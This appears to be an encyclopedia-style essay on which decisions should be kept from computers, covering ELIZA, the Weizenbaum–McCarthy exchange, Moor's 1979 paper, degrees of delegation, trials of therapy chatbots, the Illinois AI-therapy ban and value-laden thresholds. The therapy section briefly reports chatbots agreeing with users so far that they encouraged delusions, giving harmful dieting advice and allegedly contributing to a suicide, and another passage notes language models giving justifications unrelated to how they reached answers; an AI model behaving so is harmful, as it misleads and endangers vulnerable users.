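# Which Decisions Should Not Be Left to Computers

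## What it means to hand a decision to a computer

Delegation here means letting a computer settle, wholly or in part, a matter that a person would otherwise settle. Since the 1960s, philosophers and computer scientists have argued over whether some decisions should stay with people even if a computer could make them well. An early cause of the debate was ELIZA, a program that held typed conversations in English. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote it in the mid-1960s. ELIZA made no important decisions, but some people who saw it were soon ready to give such programs serious work.

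### ELIZA and its users

The program worked only with the wording of sentences. As Weizenbaum explained in *ELIZA* (1966), it scanned the user's sentence from left to right and looked up each word in a dictionary of keywords. Keywords were ranked, and if a higher-ranking one appeared later in the sentence, the program dropped the one it had already found. Each keyword had templates that split the sentence into parts. Other rules then combined some of those parts with a stock phrase, changing "you" to "I" and "me" to "you."

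Suppose a user types "You never answer me". One template for the keyword "you" matches any words, then "you", then any words, then "me". The program takes the words between "you" and "me" and puts them into a stock frame, producing the reply "What makes you think I never answer you". If the user then types "I am tired these days", another template matches "I am" and produces "How long have you been tired these days". The meaning of the words after "I am" makes no difference, so a user who typed "I am a teapot" would get "How long have you been a teapot". For a sentence with no keyword, such as "It rained on Tuesday", the program prints an empty remark such as "Please go on" or brings back something from earlier in the conversation.

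Weizenbaum kept the keywords and rules in a separate script, so that a new script could give the same program a different conversation or even a different language. The best-known script, DOCTOR, imitated a Rogerian psychotherapist, who lets the client lead and mostly reflects the client's words back. He chose this role because patients assume that a psychiatrist's questions have a purpose. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist replies "Tell me about boats", the patient does not conclude that the psychiatrist has never heard of boats. A program in that role could therefore get by with almost no knowledge of the world, because its users would supply the missing understanding.

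*Contextual Understanding by Computers* (Weizenbaum, 1967) describes how Weizenbaum's secretary, who had watched him work on ELIZA for a long time and knew it was a machine, asked to try it. After typing a few sentences, she asked him to leave the room. Weizenbaum also found that some other users were very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human. By 1976 he was writing that short exposure to a simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people" (quoted in Smithsonian magazine's *Why the Computer Scientist Behind the World's First Chatbot Dedicated His Life*).

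The story of the secretary cannot support a claim that strong. People who want privacy with a diary do not believe that the diary understands them. Weizenbaum also reported that he had told DOCTOR's users beforehand to imagine a problem, pretend they were talking to a psychiatrist and never leave that role. Some of what he saw was probably people following his instructions.

The reaction of professionals is harder to explain away. According to Smithsonian magazine, the Stanford psychiatrist Kenneth Colby promoted ELIZA's potential for treatment, and in 1975 the astronomer Carl Sagan imagined networks of terminals, like large telephone booths, where people would talk to a computer psychotherapist for a few dollars a session. Both men knew the therapist would be a machine, and they wanted to give it work that had belonged to people. Weizenbaum detested the idea. His book *Computer Power and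 Human Reason* (1976) argued that people ought to keep certain tasks from computers, whether or not computers can do them.

### Judgement, calculation and self-determination

The book's subtitle was *From Judgment to Calculation*. Calculation means reaching a conclusion by following steps that can be fully written down, while judgment means reaching one by weighing considerations when there is no agreed rule or common scale for ranking them.

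Suppose a warehouse worker has injured her back and applies to a public office for a disability benefit. The office can calculate whether her savings fall below the legal limit by adding up her accounts. It needs judgement to decide whether she could reasonably be expected to take lighter work, because that depends on her pain, her age, the jobs within reach of her home and the training she would need, and nothing fixes how to weigh these against one another.

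A computer program consists of steps that somebody or something has written down, but its output may still be a good answer to a question that people can only answer by judgement. The distinction between calculation and judgement is therefore not a line between what computers can and cannot do. An office can also turn a judgement into a calculation by decree. It might give a set number of points for being unable to climb stairs, another for being unable to sit for an hour, and set a pass mark. Whoever drew up the table judged in advance, for every claimant, how these considerations compare, and the clerk or computer that adds up the points only carries out that judgement.

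Self-determination means directing one's life by aims and reasons one has formed and can revise. The injured worker exercises it when she chooses whether to file a claim, retrain, or move in with her sister and live on less. If she lets a computer choose among these plans, she hands over part of the direction of her life. The office's ruling on her claim is not her decision, but it also affects her self-determination because it determines which plans she can afford.

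### What counts as deciding

In *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*, the philosopher James Moor (1979) distinguished two senses of "decide" to answer the worry that a computer decides nothing and only produces an outcome, as a tossed coin does. In the narrow sense, to decide is to select a course of action, as an audience member does when a conjuror says "pick any card". In the broad sense, deciding also includes investigating the possible courses of action and evaluating them, and the selection is based on that evaluation.

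Moor thought that computers could clearly do the latter, and his example was Arthur Samuel's program for playing checkers (draughts). The program looked a few moves ahead and scored each position it might reach. The simplest such score is a weighted sum, w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + …, where each f measures some arrangement of pieces and each w sets how much that arrangement counts. Samuel's program adjusted the weights as it played, sometimes against itself. It played poorly at first but improved until it beat a champion. ELIZA was much closer to the card trick. It ranked keywords and selected a reply, but it never compared two replies to see which would be better for the person typing.

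Moor denied that a decision maker has to be conscious of deciding. People often choose clothes or food without knowing why, and drivers make complicated decisions in heavy traffic while thinking about something else. These examples refute the view that every decision must be conscious, but they are weaker evidence against the view that only a being capable of consciousness can decide, since the absent-minded driver is such a being.

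Another objection is that people use computers to decide, so the people are the real decision makers. Moor replied that this confuses the ability to make decisions with the power to make them. Many Americans may have the ability to make a president's decisions, but only one at a time has the power, which comes from being in the right position and having the authority, in this case through an election. Voters use the president to make decisions, but the president is still a decision maker.

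A computer's ability to make a decision is separate from its power to make it. A computer might assess disability claims better than anyone in the office and have no authority over them, or the office might let a program as crude as ELIZA decide every claim. Moor wanted people to say that computers make decisions, partly because milder words hide how much people are giving away: "To delegate decision making power is to delegate control."

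### Five degrees of delegation

Control can pass to a computer a little at a time. In the injured worker's case, the office could set up the decision in at least five ways.

1. The computer supplies facts. It collects her medical reports, wages and savings and finds the legal limits that apply. A caseworker weighs all this and decides.
2. The computer recommends. It proposes that the office refuse the claim, perhaps with reasons, but nothing happens until the caseworker writes a decision.
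3. The computer sets the default. It prepares a refusal that goes out after ten days unless the caseworker steps in.
4. The computer decides, subject to override. The refusal takes effect at once. An override is a person's power to reverse or stop a computer's decision, and here a caseworker has that power and may use it after a complaint or unprompted.
5. The computer decides with no override. The refusal is final, and nobody at the office can change it.

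MYCIN, a medical program that Moor discussed, is an example of recommending. It asked physicians for laboratory results and details about the patient, proposed drugs for a bacterial infection, and could explain how it had reached its conclusions. Physicians could ignore its advice. Moor used an imaginary case to illustrate a decision with no override, in which computers drive cars with far fewer deaths than people do, and accidents rise sharply whenever passengers override them. He thought there would then be a moral argument for removing the override. The case is designed to favour the computer, so a benefits office would need its own evidence before using the argument.

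If the computer only supplies facts or recommends a decision, the claimant waits until the caseworker acts. Once the computer sets the default, its proposed refusal takes effect unless the caseworker intervenes, so caseworkers have to make an effort only when they disagree with it. This change can look trivial from inside the office because the same caseworker sees the same proposal on the same screen.

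The list also doesn't capture everything that a computer may take over. A computer that only supplies facts never selects the outcome, yet it may do most of the investigating, and a caseworker who sees only the records it retrieved is limited by that selection. If the computer has also done the evaluating and the caseworker just presses "refuse", the caseworker has decided only in Moor's narrow sense. The five degrees describe who formally holds the power to decide, but how much people use that power has to be found by observation.

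### Can it, may it, and what follows if it does

Computers were so limited when Weizenbaum and Moor were writing that much of this was speculation, but in late 2026 it no longer is. The leading AI systems are language models, which developers train on large amounts of text and which answer questions and carry out tasks in ordinary language. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a report from the evaluation organisation METR, tests publicly available models on abilities that matter for AI research. METR gave the models a large set of tasks that people had also done, and rated each task's difficulty by how long the people took. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in METR's original results, the length of task the leading models could complete doubled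 every four months. The new report adds far longer tasks, and some abilities are still growing exponentially. The models do less well at work that calls for judgement, where success is harder to check. They designed no evaluations that METR's staff considered useful, and they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Even so, METR rates newer models such as Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year ago. These results concern AI research and do not carry over directly to disability claims. But "computers cannot do this" is now a weak reason for keeping a decision from them, because it may stop being true within a year or two.

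People who argue about delegation often treat three questions as one. One is whether a computer can make the decision well. This depends on its competence, which is how well a decision maker performs at a given kind of decision, as shown by its record and its reasons. For the disability claim, one would have to compare the computer's decisions with those of experienced caseworkers and say what the decisions are for. Weizenbaum observed in 1967 that people understand one another only "to within acceptable tolerances", and that what is acceptable depends on the purpose. A program might understand claims well enough to sort them by urgency but not nearly well enough to refuse one.

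Whether a computer may make the decision is a question about power. Competence is relevant but doesn't settle it. A passer-by who knows benefit law thoroughly still has no authority to rule on the worker's claim. Weizenbaum argues that people should withhold some tasks from computers however capable the machines become. Moor, by contrast, would let competence and consequences decide nearly every case. He would reserve for people only the choice of the basic goals by which they judge all other decisions, such as life, happiness and truth.

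Handing a decision to a computer can also change the people involved. Suppose a computer decides disability claims well and with full authority. Caseworkers who no longer assess claims may lose the ability to do it, and new ones may never learn. The office's rules may still let them override the computer, but they would have trouble telling a sound refusal from a bad one. Claimants may also come to plan their lives around what the computer is likely to accept. Comparing the computer's decisions with the caseworkers' would not reveal these effects, at least while there are still experienced caseworkers to compare it with.

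## The view that some tasks should never be given to computers

Bruce Buchanan, a Stanford computer scientist who had worked on MYCIN, opened his *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) by calling it a book about the immorality of using computers for "tasks that ought to be done only by humans". That is a fair description, but Weizenbaum spread his reasons over several chapters and mixed them with attacks on colleagues. Put in order, the argument goes roughly like this:

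1. Nobody can set an upper bound on how intelligent a computer might become.
2. People learn part of what they know about human affairs by having a human body and by living among others who treat them as human.
3. A computer has a different history, so its intelligence will always be alien to some human concerns.
4. When a computer rules on those concerns, it does so on grounds that no person should accept, even if its answer is right.
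5. People therefore ought not to give computers tasks that turn on those concerns.

In *A Response to John McCarthy* (1976), Weizenbaum repeated his book's statement that he saw "no way to put a bound" on a computer's intelligence. He also thought it wrong to argue that computers cannot do something merely because nobody yet knows how to make them do it. The rise of language models therefore does not contradict his view on this point.

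Front Porch Republic's *When Humans Prefer a Machine* (2025) quotes passages in which Weizenbaum gives his reasons for the second step. Some human knowledge is "kinesthetic", he wrote, and acquiring it "involves having a hand to say the very least". Someone who has lifted and washed a dying parent, for instance, has learned things from doing so and could put only some of them into words. Weizenbaum held that any description of such knowledge in symbols loses information that is essential for some human purposes. He did not show how much it loses, or for which purposes, and much of his argument depends on that. At one point he called the question of how a human's socialization differs from a machine's "ludicrous, if indeed not obscene". *Human-like Computers* remarks that he found the answer too obvious to give there.

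The claim about unacceptable grounds is the most important one and the least explained. *Judging Computation* (Berry, 2024) quotes a long passage in which Weizenbaum grants that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgements. He thought a computer may sometimes even reach a "correct" decision, but "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept". This implies a permanent ban. A few lines later he argues more modestly that because people cannot "now" make computers wise, they should not "now" give them tasks that call for wisdom. That ban would lapse if somebody learned to make computers wise. It is easier to defend, but it comes close to an ordinary claim about competence, and most of what Weizenbaum wrote supports the permanent ban.

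Some summaries, including Just Tech's *Computer Power and Human Reason*, credit Weizenbaum with a crucial distinction between deciding, which a program can do, and choosing, which takes human judgement. His argument doesn't depend on this distinction, and he used terms less consistently than it suggests. He wrote in one place that "judgment" is not the proper word for a conclusion that a machine reaches by logic alone, and in another that computers can make "psychiatric judgments".

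### What he wanted to rule out

Weizenbaum argued that people should avoid two kinds of computer application. He called one kind obscene, meaning that its "very contemplation ought to give rise to feelings of disgust in every civilized person". His example was a proposal to connect an animal's visual system and brain to a computer. He also included every project that would substitute a computer for a human function involving "interpersonal respect, understanding, and love".

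The other kind has side effects that are irreversible and not entirely foreseeable, and his example was automatic speech recognition. He was less absolute about this kind. He wanted people to think very carefully before starting such an application, and to drop it unless it met a pressing human need that they could not readily meet another way.

Disgust is a poor guide, since the psychiatrists who welcomed ELIZA were presumably civilised people and felt none. Surgeons have since implanted electrodes that let paralysed people move a cursor by thinking. The technique grew out of experiments connecting monkeys' brains to computers, and few people now find the result obscene. Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on education and technology, thinks that Weizenbaum argued eloquently for moral limits on science but much less well for these particular tests. Weizenbaum admitted that his judgements had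 "no moral force except on myself". He was telling his colleagues what he would refuse to work on and urging them to find the courage to examine their own work.

### Colby's computer psychotherapist

Psychotherapy was the case Weizenbaum cared about most. In 1966, the year he published ELIZA, Colby, Watt and Gilbert described a similar program of their own in *A computer method of psychotherapy*. They argued that, with more work, it could help mental hospitals that were short of therapists, because one computer serving many users at once could handle several hundred patients an hour. Human therapists would remain, helping to design and run the system, but would no longer have to work with one patient at a time. They also described a therapist as an information processor and decision maker who follows rules tied to short-range and long-range goals.

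This description of the therapist seems to have disturbed Weizenbaum at least as much as the program did. He asked what image of a patient a psychiatrist could have if he saw himself "as an information processor following rules". Weizenbaum had assumed that helping someone with emotional problems required sharing in that person's experience of them and coming to understand them partly through empathy. The German computer scientist Klaus Fuchs-Kittowski, who knew him, recalls in *Against the Power of Computers and the Destruction of Reason* (2023) that Weizenbaum called the use of ELIZA for therapy "cheating". A therapist has to understand the client's particular situation, and Weizenbaum thought a computer could not do this because it has no feelings.

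Colby had a point, though. When a hospital has no therapists to spare, the alternative to a machine for many patients is a hurried appointment or nothing at all, rather than an attentive therapist. If machine therapy is wrong in principle, it is wrong for these patients too, and Weizenbaum had to explain why when John McCarthy pressed him.

### The exchange with McCarthy

McCarthy, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence" and directed Stanford's AI laboratory, circulated a hostile review of Weizenbaum's book in early 1976. He saw no objection to machine therapy if it cured people. Weizenbaum answered that prefrontal lobotomy, an operation that cuts connections in the front of the brain, also "cures" certain mental disorders, and asked what harm it did to the patient and the surgeon. He believed machine therapy would create an image of what it means to be human that was "prohibitively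 costly to human culture".

He explained this with the example of surgeons, who need some psychological distance to cut into living flesh. But after years of seeing patients as objects to cut and sew, many come to see everyone that way, especially themselves. In his view, treating someone as less than a whole person dehumanises them, so surgeons should keep some sense of the patient as a whole person. He thought it even more important that nobody encourage patients to see themselves as mere objects, and he feared that therapy by computer "necessarily induces just this kind of self-image".

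McCarthy (1976), in *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate*, objected to this use of "cure". He wrote that lobotomy doesn't cure people if it destroys essential parts of their personalities. This changes the argument, because if "cure" covers everything that happens to the patient, a damaged self-image becomes a side effect that researchers can look for. McCarthy wanted to debate whether a psychiatric program would still be immoral if its makers took medicine's customary precautions "for testing efficacy and side-effects". He thought the work premature until researchers understood mental processes better, and he knew of no existing program that he would support.

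McCarthy also attacked the claim that a different history makes an intelligence alien. His example was deaf-blind people, who "develop world-views surprisingly similar" to everyone else's. The example shows that a mind can lose two of its main sources of experience without becoming alien. But deaf-blind people have human bodies, get tired and hungry, and usually grow up with people who care for them. Helen Keller, who lost her sight and hearing before she was two, learned words when her teacher spelled them into her palm. She therefore had what Weizenbaum thought was the minimum needed, a hand. A stronger counterexample would be something that understood people well without a human body or upbringing. McCarthy had none in 1976. Language models come closer, since they have no bodies but learn from an enormous amount of writing by people who do.

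McCarthy then reasonably asked for a definition of obscenity in research, and asked how "a poor AI graduate student" could be sure of not committing it. He worried that once people regarded Colby's work as obscene, some would start looking for ways to stop it. The passages that he and other critics disputed offer little more than disgust as a definition, which doesn't help the student. Weizenbaum's remarks about surgeons suggest a better definition, that an application is obscene if it leads people to see themselves or others as objects, and the student could at least look for evidence of that.

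Weizenbaum conceded little in the exchange. He accepted that one main point of the book was that there are tasks computers should not do, and he agreed with McCarthy that computers should not do what nobody should do. According to Fuchs-Kittowski, he offered this to a conference working group in 1979 as a minimal rule for computer scientists: "Don't use computers to do what people ought not do". The rule doesn't cover psychotherapy, because both he and McCarthy thought people should sometimes practise it. He accepted that "One may disagree with this belief" about the cost to human culture, provided one first understood it. He denied having set limits to a computer's reasoning power or wanting to go back to a time before technology. McCarthy withdrew a remark that science is the main source of knowledge after Weizenbaum asked him whether he relied on science to know who his father was.

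### Can an informed outsider judge?

Moor objected to the claim about unacceptable grounds. He argued that an outsider can be competent if well informed. A judge who has never been poor may rule soundly on a tenant's debts, and a childless doctor may be excellent with children. He also found the word "bases" ambiguous. It might mean the evidence and standards behind a decision, and a computer's bases could then be acceptable, since it could apply the same medical reports and legal tests to the injured worker's disability claim that a good caseworker would use. Or it might mean the inner process that produced the decision. A computer's inner process is foreign to us, but people also assess judges by their stated reasons and record, without inspecting their brains.

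Weizenbaum's best reply is that such a judge, though he has never been poor, has been ashamed and afraid of losing something, and he draws on this when he considers what eviction would mean to the tenant. A computer might give the same reasons word for word without ever having felt anything similar. This could make it unreliable in unusual cases, where the written standards give no answer and the decision maker has to sense what is important. That is a claim about competence, and a long enough record of correct decisions could prove it wrong. The difference could also matter because being understood by someone is part of what a person came for. No record of correct decisions would meet this objection, but it holds for far fewer tasks. It suits therapy well but the disability claim rather badly, since the injured worker mainly wants the right ruling.

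Two scientists who wrote about Weizenbaum's book in 1976 accepted that computers would lack human experience but drew weaker conclusions from this than he did. Benjamin Kuipers, then at MIT's AI laboratory, expected "an enormous cultural gulf" between people and any intelligent computer. In *Some thoughts on Joe Weizenbaum's book*, he argued that psychiatrists and judges need to share a good deal of culture with the people they deal with. He concluded that a computer would be unsuitable for either role, but called this a technical judgement, not a moral one. If so, the judgement could change as the gulf narrowed.

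The geneticist Joshua Lederberg (1976) thought that most of Weizenbaum's arguments about the limits of computers merely repeated a personal faith. He found one "persuasive kernel" in them, the claim that compassion and judgement need "the life-long experience of having been human". He thought it unlikely and undesirable that machines would ever have that experience. He added that people should hold those they trust for ethical leadership to the same standard. This is a useful correction, because Weizenbaum tends to compare an actual machine with an ideally wise person.

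### Speech recognition

Weizenbaum warned against speech recognition, and his warning can now be checked against what happened. His reasons appear in *And finally …*, a lecture slide from the University of St Andrews that ends "Sorry Joe, AI is out there…". According to the slide, he objected that the system might cost more than even a large hospital could pay, that the navy might use it to control ships by voice, and that listening machines might monitor telephones.

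He was wrong about the cost of speech recognition, which now comes free with an ordinary phone. Social Science Space's *the robot will see you now* (2022) described it as already highly sophisticated. Doctors dictate notes with it, deaf people read live captions, and people who cannot use a keyboard write by speaking. He seems not to have considered these uses when he doubted that the technology met a pressing need.

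Weizenbaum was much closer to the truth about surveillance. McCarthy accused him of claiming that the Defense Department paid for speech research in order to listen to telephone calls. Weizenbaum denied saying so, but he did believe that governments and other large organisations would use the technology for snooping once they had it. He cited a 1975 newspaper report that the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the United States, was already using computers to sort cable and telex messages, and he argued that only technical limits kept telephone calls out of the system. In 2015 *The Intercept* reported, from documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the NSA had for years been turning recorded calls into rough text that analysts could search.

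So the danger was real, but avoiding speech recognition would still have been a mistake, or at least a precaution that gave up a great deal. Lederberg pointed out at the time that machines that understood speech might make large-scale wiretapping irresistible, but might also free millions of office workers from transcribing other people's words. He did not share Weizenbaum's confidence about which innovations are dangerous, and he noted that one could still argue the case against Gutenberg or Faraday. His doubt seems right, because almost every important invention has irreversible effects that nobody fully foresees. This test therefore covers too much to serve as a ban, and works better as a reason to ask early who will use a technology and what law will restrain them. Recognising speech also delegates little judgement to the computer, and the worry about telephones is what an agency does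 with the transcripts.

### Therapy by language model

Machine therapy is the harder case, and many people now want it. Front Porch Republic cites a 2025 Common Sense Media survey which found that more than half of American teenagers regularly used AI companions, and that 31% of those users found talking to them at least as satisfying as talking to people. It also cites a 2022 study in which 55% of the sample preferred "AI-based therapy". Weizenbaum had asked whether preferring therapy from machines really helps people in an already machine-like world.

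Heinz and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, tested Therabot, a language model that a team at Dartmouth College had built for therapy. They recruited 210 adults who had significant symptoms of depression or generalised anxiety, or were at high risk of an eating disorder. They randomly assigned 106 to use Therabot for four weeks and the other 104 to a waiting list. After four weeks, the depression scores of people with depression, on a scale from 0 to 27, had fallen by an average of 6.1 points in the Therabot group and 2.6 points in the waiting-list group. After eight weeks, they had fallen by 7.9 and 4.2 points. Anxiety scores had fallen by 2.3 points with Therabot and 0.1 on the waiting list after four weeks, and by 3.2 and 1.1 points after eight. People at risk of an eating disorder also improved more with Therabot. On average,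 participants used Therabot for more than six hours, and they rated their bond with it about as highly as patients usually rate their bond with a human therapist.

These effects are large, but the trial compared Therabot with a waiting list of people who received no treatment. It therefore does not show whether a human therapist would have done better, or how much of the benefit came from just having something responsive to write to. Staff also watched the conversations and stepped in 15 times over safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply.

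Another trial, reported in *The use of artificial intelligence in psychotherapy* (Spytska, 2025), did include human therapists. It followed 104 women with anxiety disorders living in active war zones. Half had daily support from a chatbot called Friend, and half saw a therapist for an hour three times a week. Anxiety fell by 30% to 35% in the chatbot group, depending on the scale, and by 45% to 50% in the therapist group. The therapists did better, but few health services could afford three hours of therapy a week for everyone who needs it.

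Outside trials, some chatbots have failed seriously. In 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association, an American charity, took down its chatbot Tessa after users reported that it gave them dieting advice. Moore and colleagues (2025), in *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers*, found that language models showed stigma towards people with some mental illnesses and sometimes encouraged delusional thinking, probably because the models tend to agree with their users. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old boy sued OpenAI, alleging that its general-purpose chatbot ChatGPT had contributed to his suicide. OpenAI denies responsibility.

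Neither the good results nor the failures settle the matter as Weizenbaum saw it. The failures do support Kuipers's technical objection and the temporary ban, which would last only until computers become wise. Better programs would weaken both. Evidence could also test Weizenbaum's fear about patients' self-image, as McCarthy's reply implied. Researchers could ask patients before and after treatment how they see themselves and other people. The ratings of the bond with Therabot already count somewhat against him, since patients who felt like objects would be unlikely to describe the relationship so warmly. However, eight weeks is a short time to look for such a change.

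The damage to human culture that he feared is harder to study. A trial that assigns individuals at random cannot detect it, because both groups live in the same culture. Researchers would have to follow whole communities for years.

The remaining claim is the moral one, that a suffering person ought to have the understanding of someone who can actually understand. "Respect, understanding, and love are not technical problems," he wrote. A drop in a depression score can't refute this, and neither can a patient's warm rating of the program, which he would probably have taken as a sign of how well the illusion worked. But if even a patient's recovery and gratitude are treated as signs of the illusion, no evidence could ever count against him, and the claim rests only on its moral appeal. That appeal is a good reason to train and pay more human therapists, and to make sure that patients know what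 they are talking to. It seems too weak to justify withholding a program that works from an adult who understands what it is and has no therapist to turn to.

Illinois nevertheless banned AI therapy in August 2025, when the governor signed the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act. The act allows only licensed professionals to provide therapy. They may use AI for administrative work and some supporting tasks, but they may not let it communicate therapeutically with clients or make therapeutic decisions on its own, and they must review and approve any treatment plan it draws up. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000. State officials defended the act mainly as protection from unqualified products, which is an argument about competence. Yet the act makes no exception for programs that have done well in trials, so in practice it comes close to the rule Weizenbaum wanted,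 though mostly for different reasons. The act is harder to apply to general-purpose chatbots that no company advertises as therapy, though many people use them for it.

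## The view that only the choice of basic goals is reserved for people

The Illinois act bars computers from a kind of task, however well they perform it. Moor thought that most such rules would sometimes do more harm than good. In his 1979 paper, he wanted people to find out, for each kind of decision, how well a computer makes it and what happens when it is allowed to. He reserved only the choice of basic goals for people.

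### Competence as a matter of evidence

Moor called his position empiricist. He argued that how well a computer performs an intellectual activity is a matter of fact, and that people can gather evidence about it. For most activities, nobody in 1979 knew whether computers would ever do as well as people.

This put Moor at odds with confident predictions on both sides. The AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell had predicted in 1958 that machines would handle the whole range of human problems "in the visible future". The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus concluded in 1972 that further significant progress was "extremely unlikely", partly because people grasp a whole situation at once, without conscious analysis. Moor agreed that people do this, and that computers were bad at puns, but he argued that unconscious thinking might still consist of steps that a computer could carry out. He pointed to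 DENDRAL, a program that worked out the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements. For certain families of molecules, it was an expert even by the standard of the best human chemists, but in most of chemistry, computers chose hypotheses no better than a novice.

Moor also considered the logicians' proof that no program can tell, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop or run for ever. He answered that people seem to have the same limitation, and that computers would probably be better than people at the cases either could manage. The relevant comparison is between the computer and the person who would otherwise decide.

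The evidence for competence depends on the kind of decision. Moor called standards clear when people can judge every decision right or wrong, as with a bet on a horse race. Someone who regularly picks winners is competent even if she can't explain how, and good reasons don't make up for regularly picking losers. When standards are fuzzy, people often can't tell whether a decision was correct, so the fuzzier the standards, the more the reasons for the decision matter. For example, nobody can count a professor's "correct" grades, but a colleague can ask why one essay got a B and judge the answer.

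Moor's example of a computer that could give reasons under fuzzy standards was the medical program MYCIN. It drew its reasons from over 200 rules, each stating some conditions and what to conclude if they held. In a preliminary evaluation, experts found its recommended therapy acceptable in 75% of cases. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often experts accepted one another's recommendations. Moor noted that they disagreed about some therapies, but he gave no figure for how often they accepted each other's.

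Moor did not require people to inspect a computer's inner workings before trusting it, but he thought inspection was useful in practice because a program that generally performs well may still have hidden faults. MYCIN was fairly easy to inspect, since its explanations cited the rules it had used. A language model, however, can write a persuasive justification that has little to do with how it reached its answer. Its reasons are still worth checking, but they are weaker evidence than MYCIN's of how the system will handle the next case.

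### Three rules and their exceptions

Moor asked whether people should forbid even a competent computer from making certain decisions, and he considered three rules that sound sensible.

One view is that computers should never make decisions that people want to make. Moor had some sympathy with this, because a computer could competently decide which shoe you put on first in the morning, but your life would be worse if it did. But if a computer's diagnoses and treatments saved many more lives than human doctors' did, he thought there would be a powerful moral argument for letting it decide, whatever people wanted.

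Moor therefore treated the freedom to decide as a good that other goods can outweigh. This seems easier to accept in his medical case, where so many lives are at stake, than in the case of the injured worker choosing whether to retrain or move in with her sister. In Moor's view, her wish to choose for herself counts heavily, but the benefits of letting a computer choose could in principle outweigh it if the computer chose well enough.

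Another rule is that computers should never make decisions that people make more competently. Moor's counterexamples were some kinds of factory work and long space journeys. These can be so boring, time-consuming or dangerous that it would be better to accept somewhat worse decisions from a computer than to put a person through them.

The rule he found most reasonable was that computers should never make decisions that people cannot override. He argued against it with his example of imaginary computer-driven cars, whose passengers cause accidents when they take over.

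These examples show that each rule has exceptions, but not that people should drop the rules and judge every case separately. A benefits office that forbids final decisions by computer will get worse results in the few cases where human overrides do harm. But if the office allows exceptions, someone has to recognise them, and that person may be under pressure to save money. Moor himself warned that economic incentives could keep people from asking whether a computer should be deciding, which is a good argument for keeping some imperfect rules.

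### The decision that Moor reserved

Moor thought people should treat computer decision makers as instruments. They should use one when it serves their goals better than the alternative, considering all the consequences and not only the quality of the decisions. It follows from this view that computers should never decide what our basic goals are, or which of them take priority.

Moor's list of basic goals included human life and happiness, less suffering, and the search for truth and understanding. By definition, people have no further goals to check these against. If a computer replaced them, people could judge the change only by the goals it had replaced. Moor's examples of such a change were a computer that promoted the welfare of computers at the expense of human welfare, and one that took inconsistency to be the mark of good reasoning. He wanted computers to work for human ends, and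 a computer that chooses the ends is no longer doing that, however well it chooses. As he put it, the ban covers only deciding, so a computer could still set out the arguments for valuing liberty above safety, provided that people made the choice.

Moor thought people would lose little by barring computers from choosing basic goals, because these goals stay fairly constant and people rarely decide to change them. For all other decisions, he gave two questions that people must keep asking. First, what is the nature of the computer's competence, and how has it been demonstrated? Second, given our basic goals, why is it better to use a computer here than a person?

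The disability office could answer the competence question with a record of past rulings and the reasons for them. It might answer the other question by showing that claimants wait two weeks instead of six months. If its only answer is that the computer costs less, the office has a reason to use it, but the injured worker might not think that reason is a good one.

### Values in ordinary decisions

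Deborah Johnson, a philosopher at the University of Virginia who has worked on computer ethics for decades, thinks Moor's exception cannot work as he intended. In *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'* (2025), she argues that people cannot keep the choice of values away from computers, because of the nature of values and how they are intertwined with computer decision making.

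An earlier paper, *The sociotechnical entanglement of AI and values* (Johnson and Verdicchio, 2024), describes social values more fully, as abstract ideas that people have to interpret and whose interpretation changes. For instance, respect for persons had no connection with medicine until the 1970s, when people began to take it to mean that doctors must get patients' informed consent before experimenting on them. If this is right, people cannot write down their basic goals once and leave a computer to apply them, because applying the goals partly determines what they mean.

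Johnson and Verdicchio also discuss a 2019 study by Lambrecht and Tucker of an online advertisement for jobs in science and technology. The advertisement was deliberately gender-neutral. A program auctioned each chance to show an advertisement to a user, and advertisers of consumer products bid more to reach young women, so women cost more to reach and fewer of them than men saw the job advertisement. Nobody had given the program a goal about women's careers, and its code contained none. Johnson and Verdicchio conclude that people attribute values to the whole system of programs, advertisers and users because of its effects, and that the values are not "in" the code at all.

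Moor knew that programs involve value judgements. In *What Is Computer Ethics?* (1985), he discussed SABRE, an airline booking program that sometimes suggested an American Airlines flight when a better one was available. He added that even an unbiased program needs an order for listing flights and a limit on how far past the requested time to search, and that each of these choices builds some value into the program.

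He could reply to Johnson that these are small matters. Listing airlines alphabetically somewhat affects which ones get business, but it does not involve choosing between human life and the search for truth. Johnson's objection is much more serious if ordinary decisions also involve ranking basic goals.

### Setting the threshold of a fraud score

Suppose a benefits office has 100,000 claimants, of whom 1,000 are committing fraud. A computer scores each claimant on how likely they are to be committing fraud, and the office investigates everyone who scores above a threshold. The office can choose between two thresholds or investigate nobody.

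| Choice | Frauds caught | Frauds missed | Innocent people flagged | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower threshold | 900 | 100 | 4,950 | 5,050 |
| Higher threshold | 700 | 300 | 990 | 1,290 |
| Flag nobody | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |

The score and the computer's competence are the same in every row. Moving from the higher threshold to the lower one catches 200 more frauds and flags 3,960 more innocent people, or about 20 for each extra fraud. Someone who thinks a missed fraud is 30 times as bad as flagging an innocent person should choose the lower threshold, while someone who thinks it is 10 times as bad should choose the higher one. Whoever sets the threshold is therefore weighing, perhaps without noticing, how much it matters to protect public money against how much it matters to protect honest people from suspicion.

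The office can't avoid ranking the two kinds of error by asking for the most accurate result. Fraud is so rare that flagging nobody makes the fewest errors, but it also catches no one. Counting errors without weighting them is also a ranking, because it treats a missed fraud and a false suspicion as equally bad.

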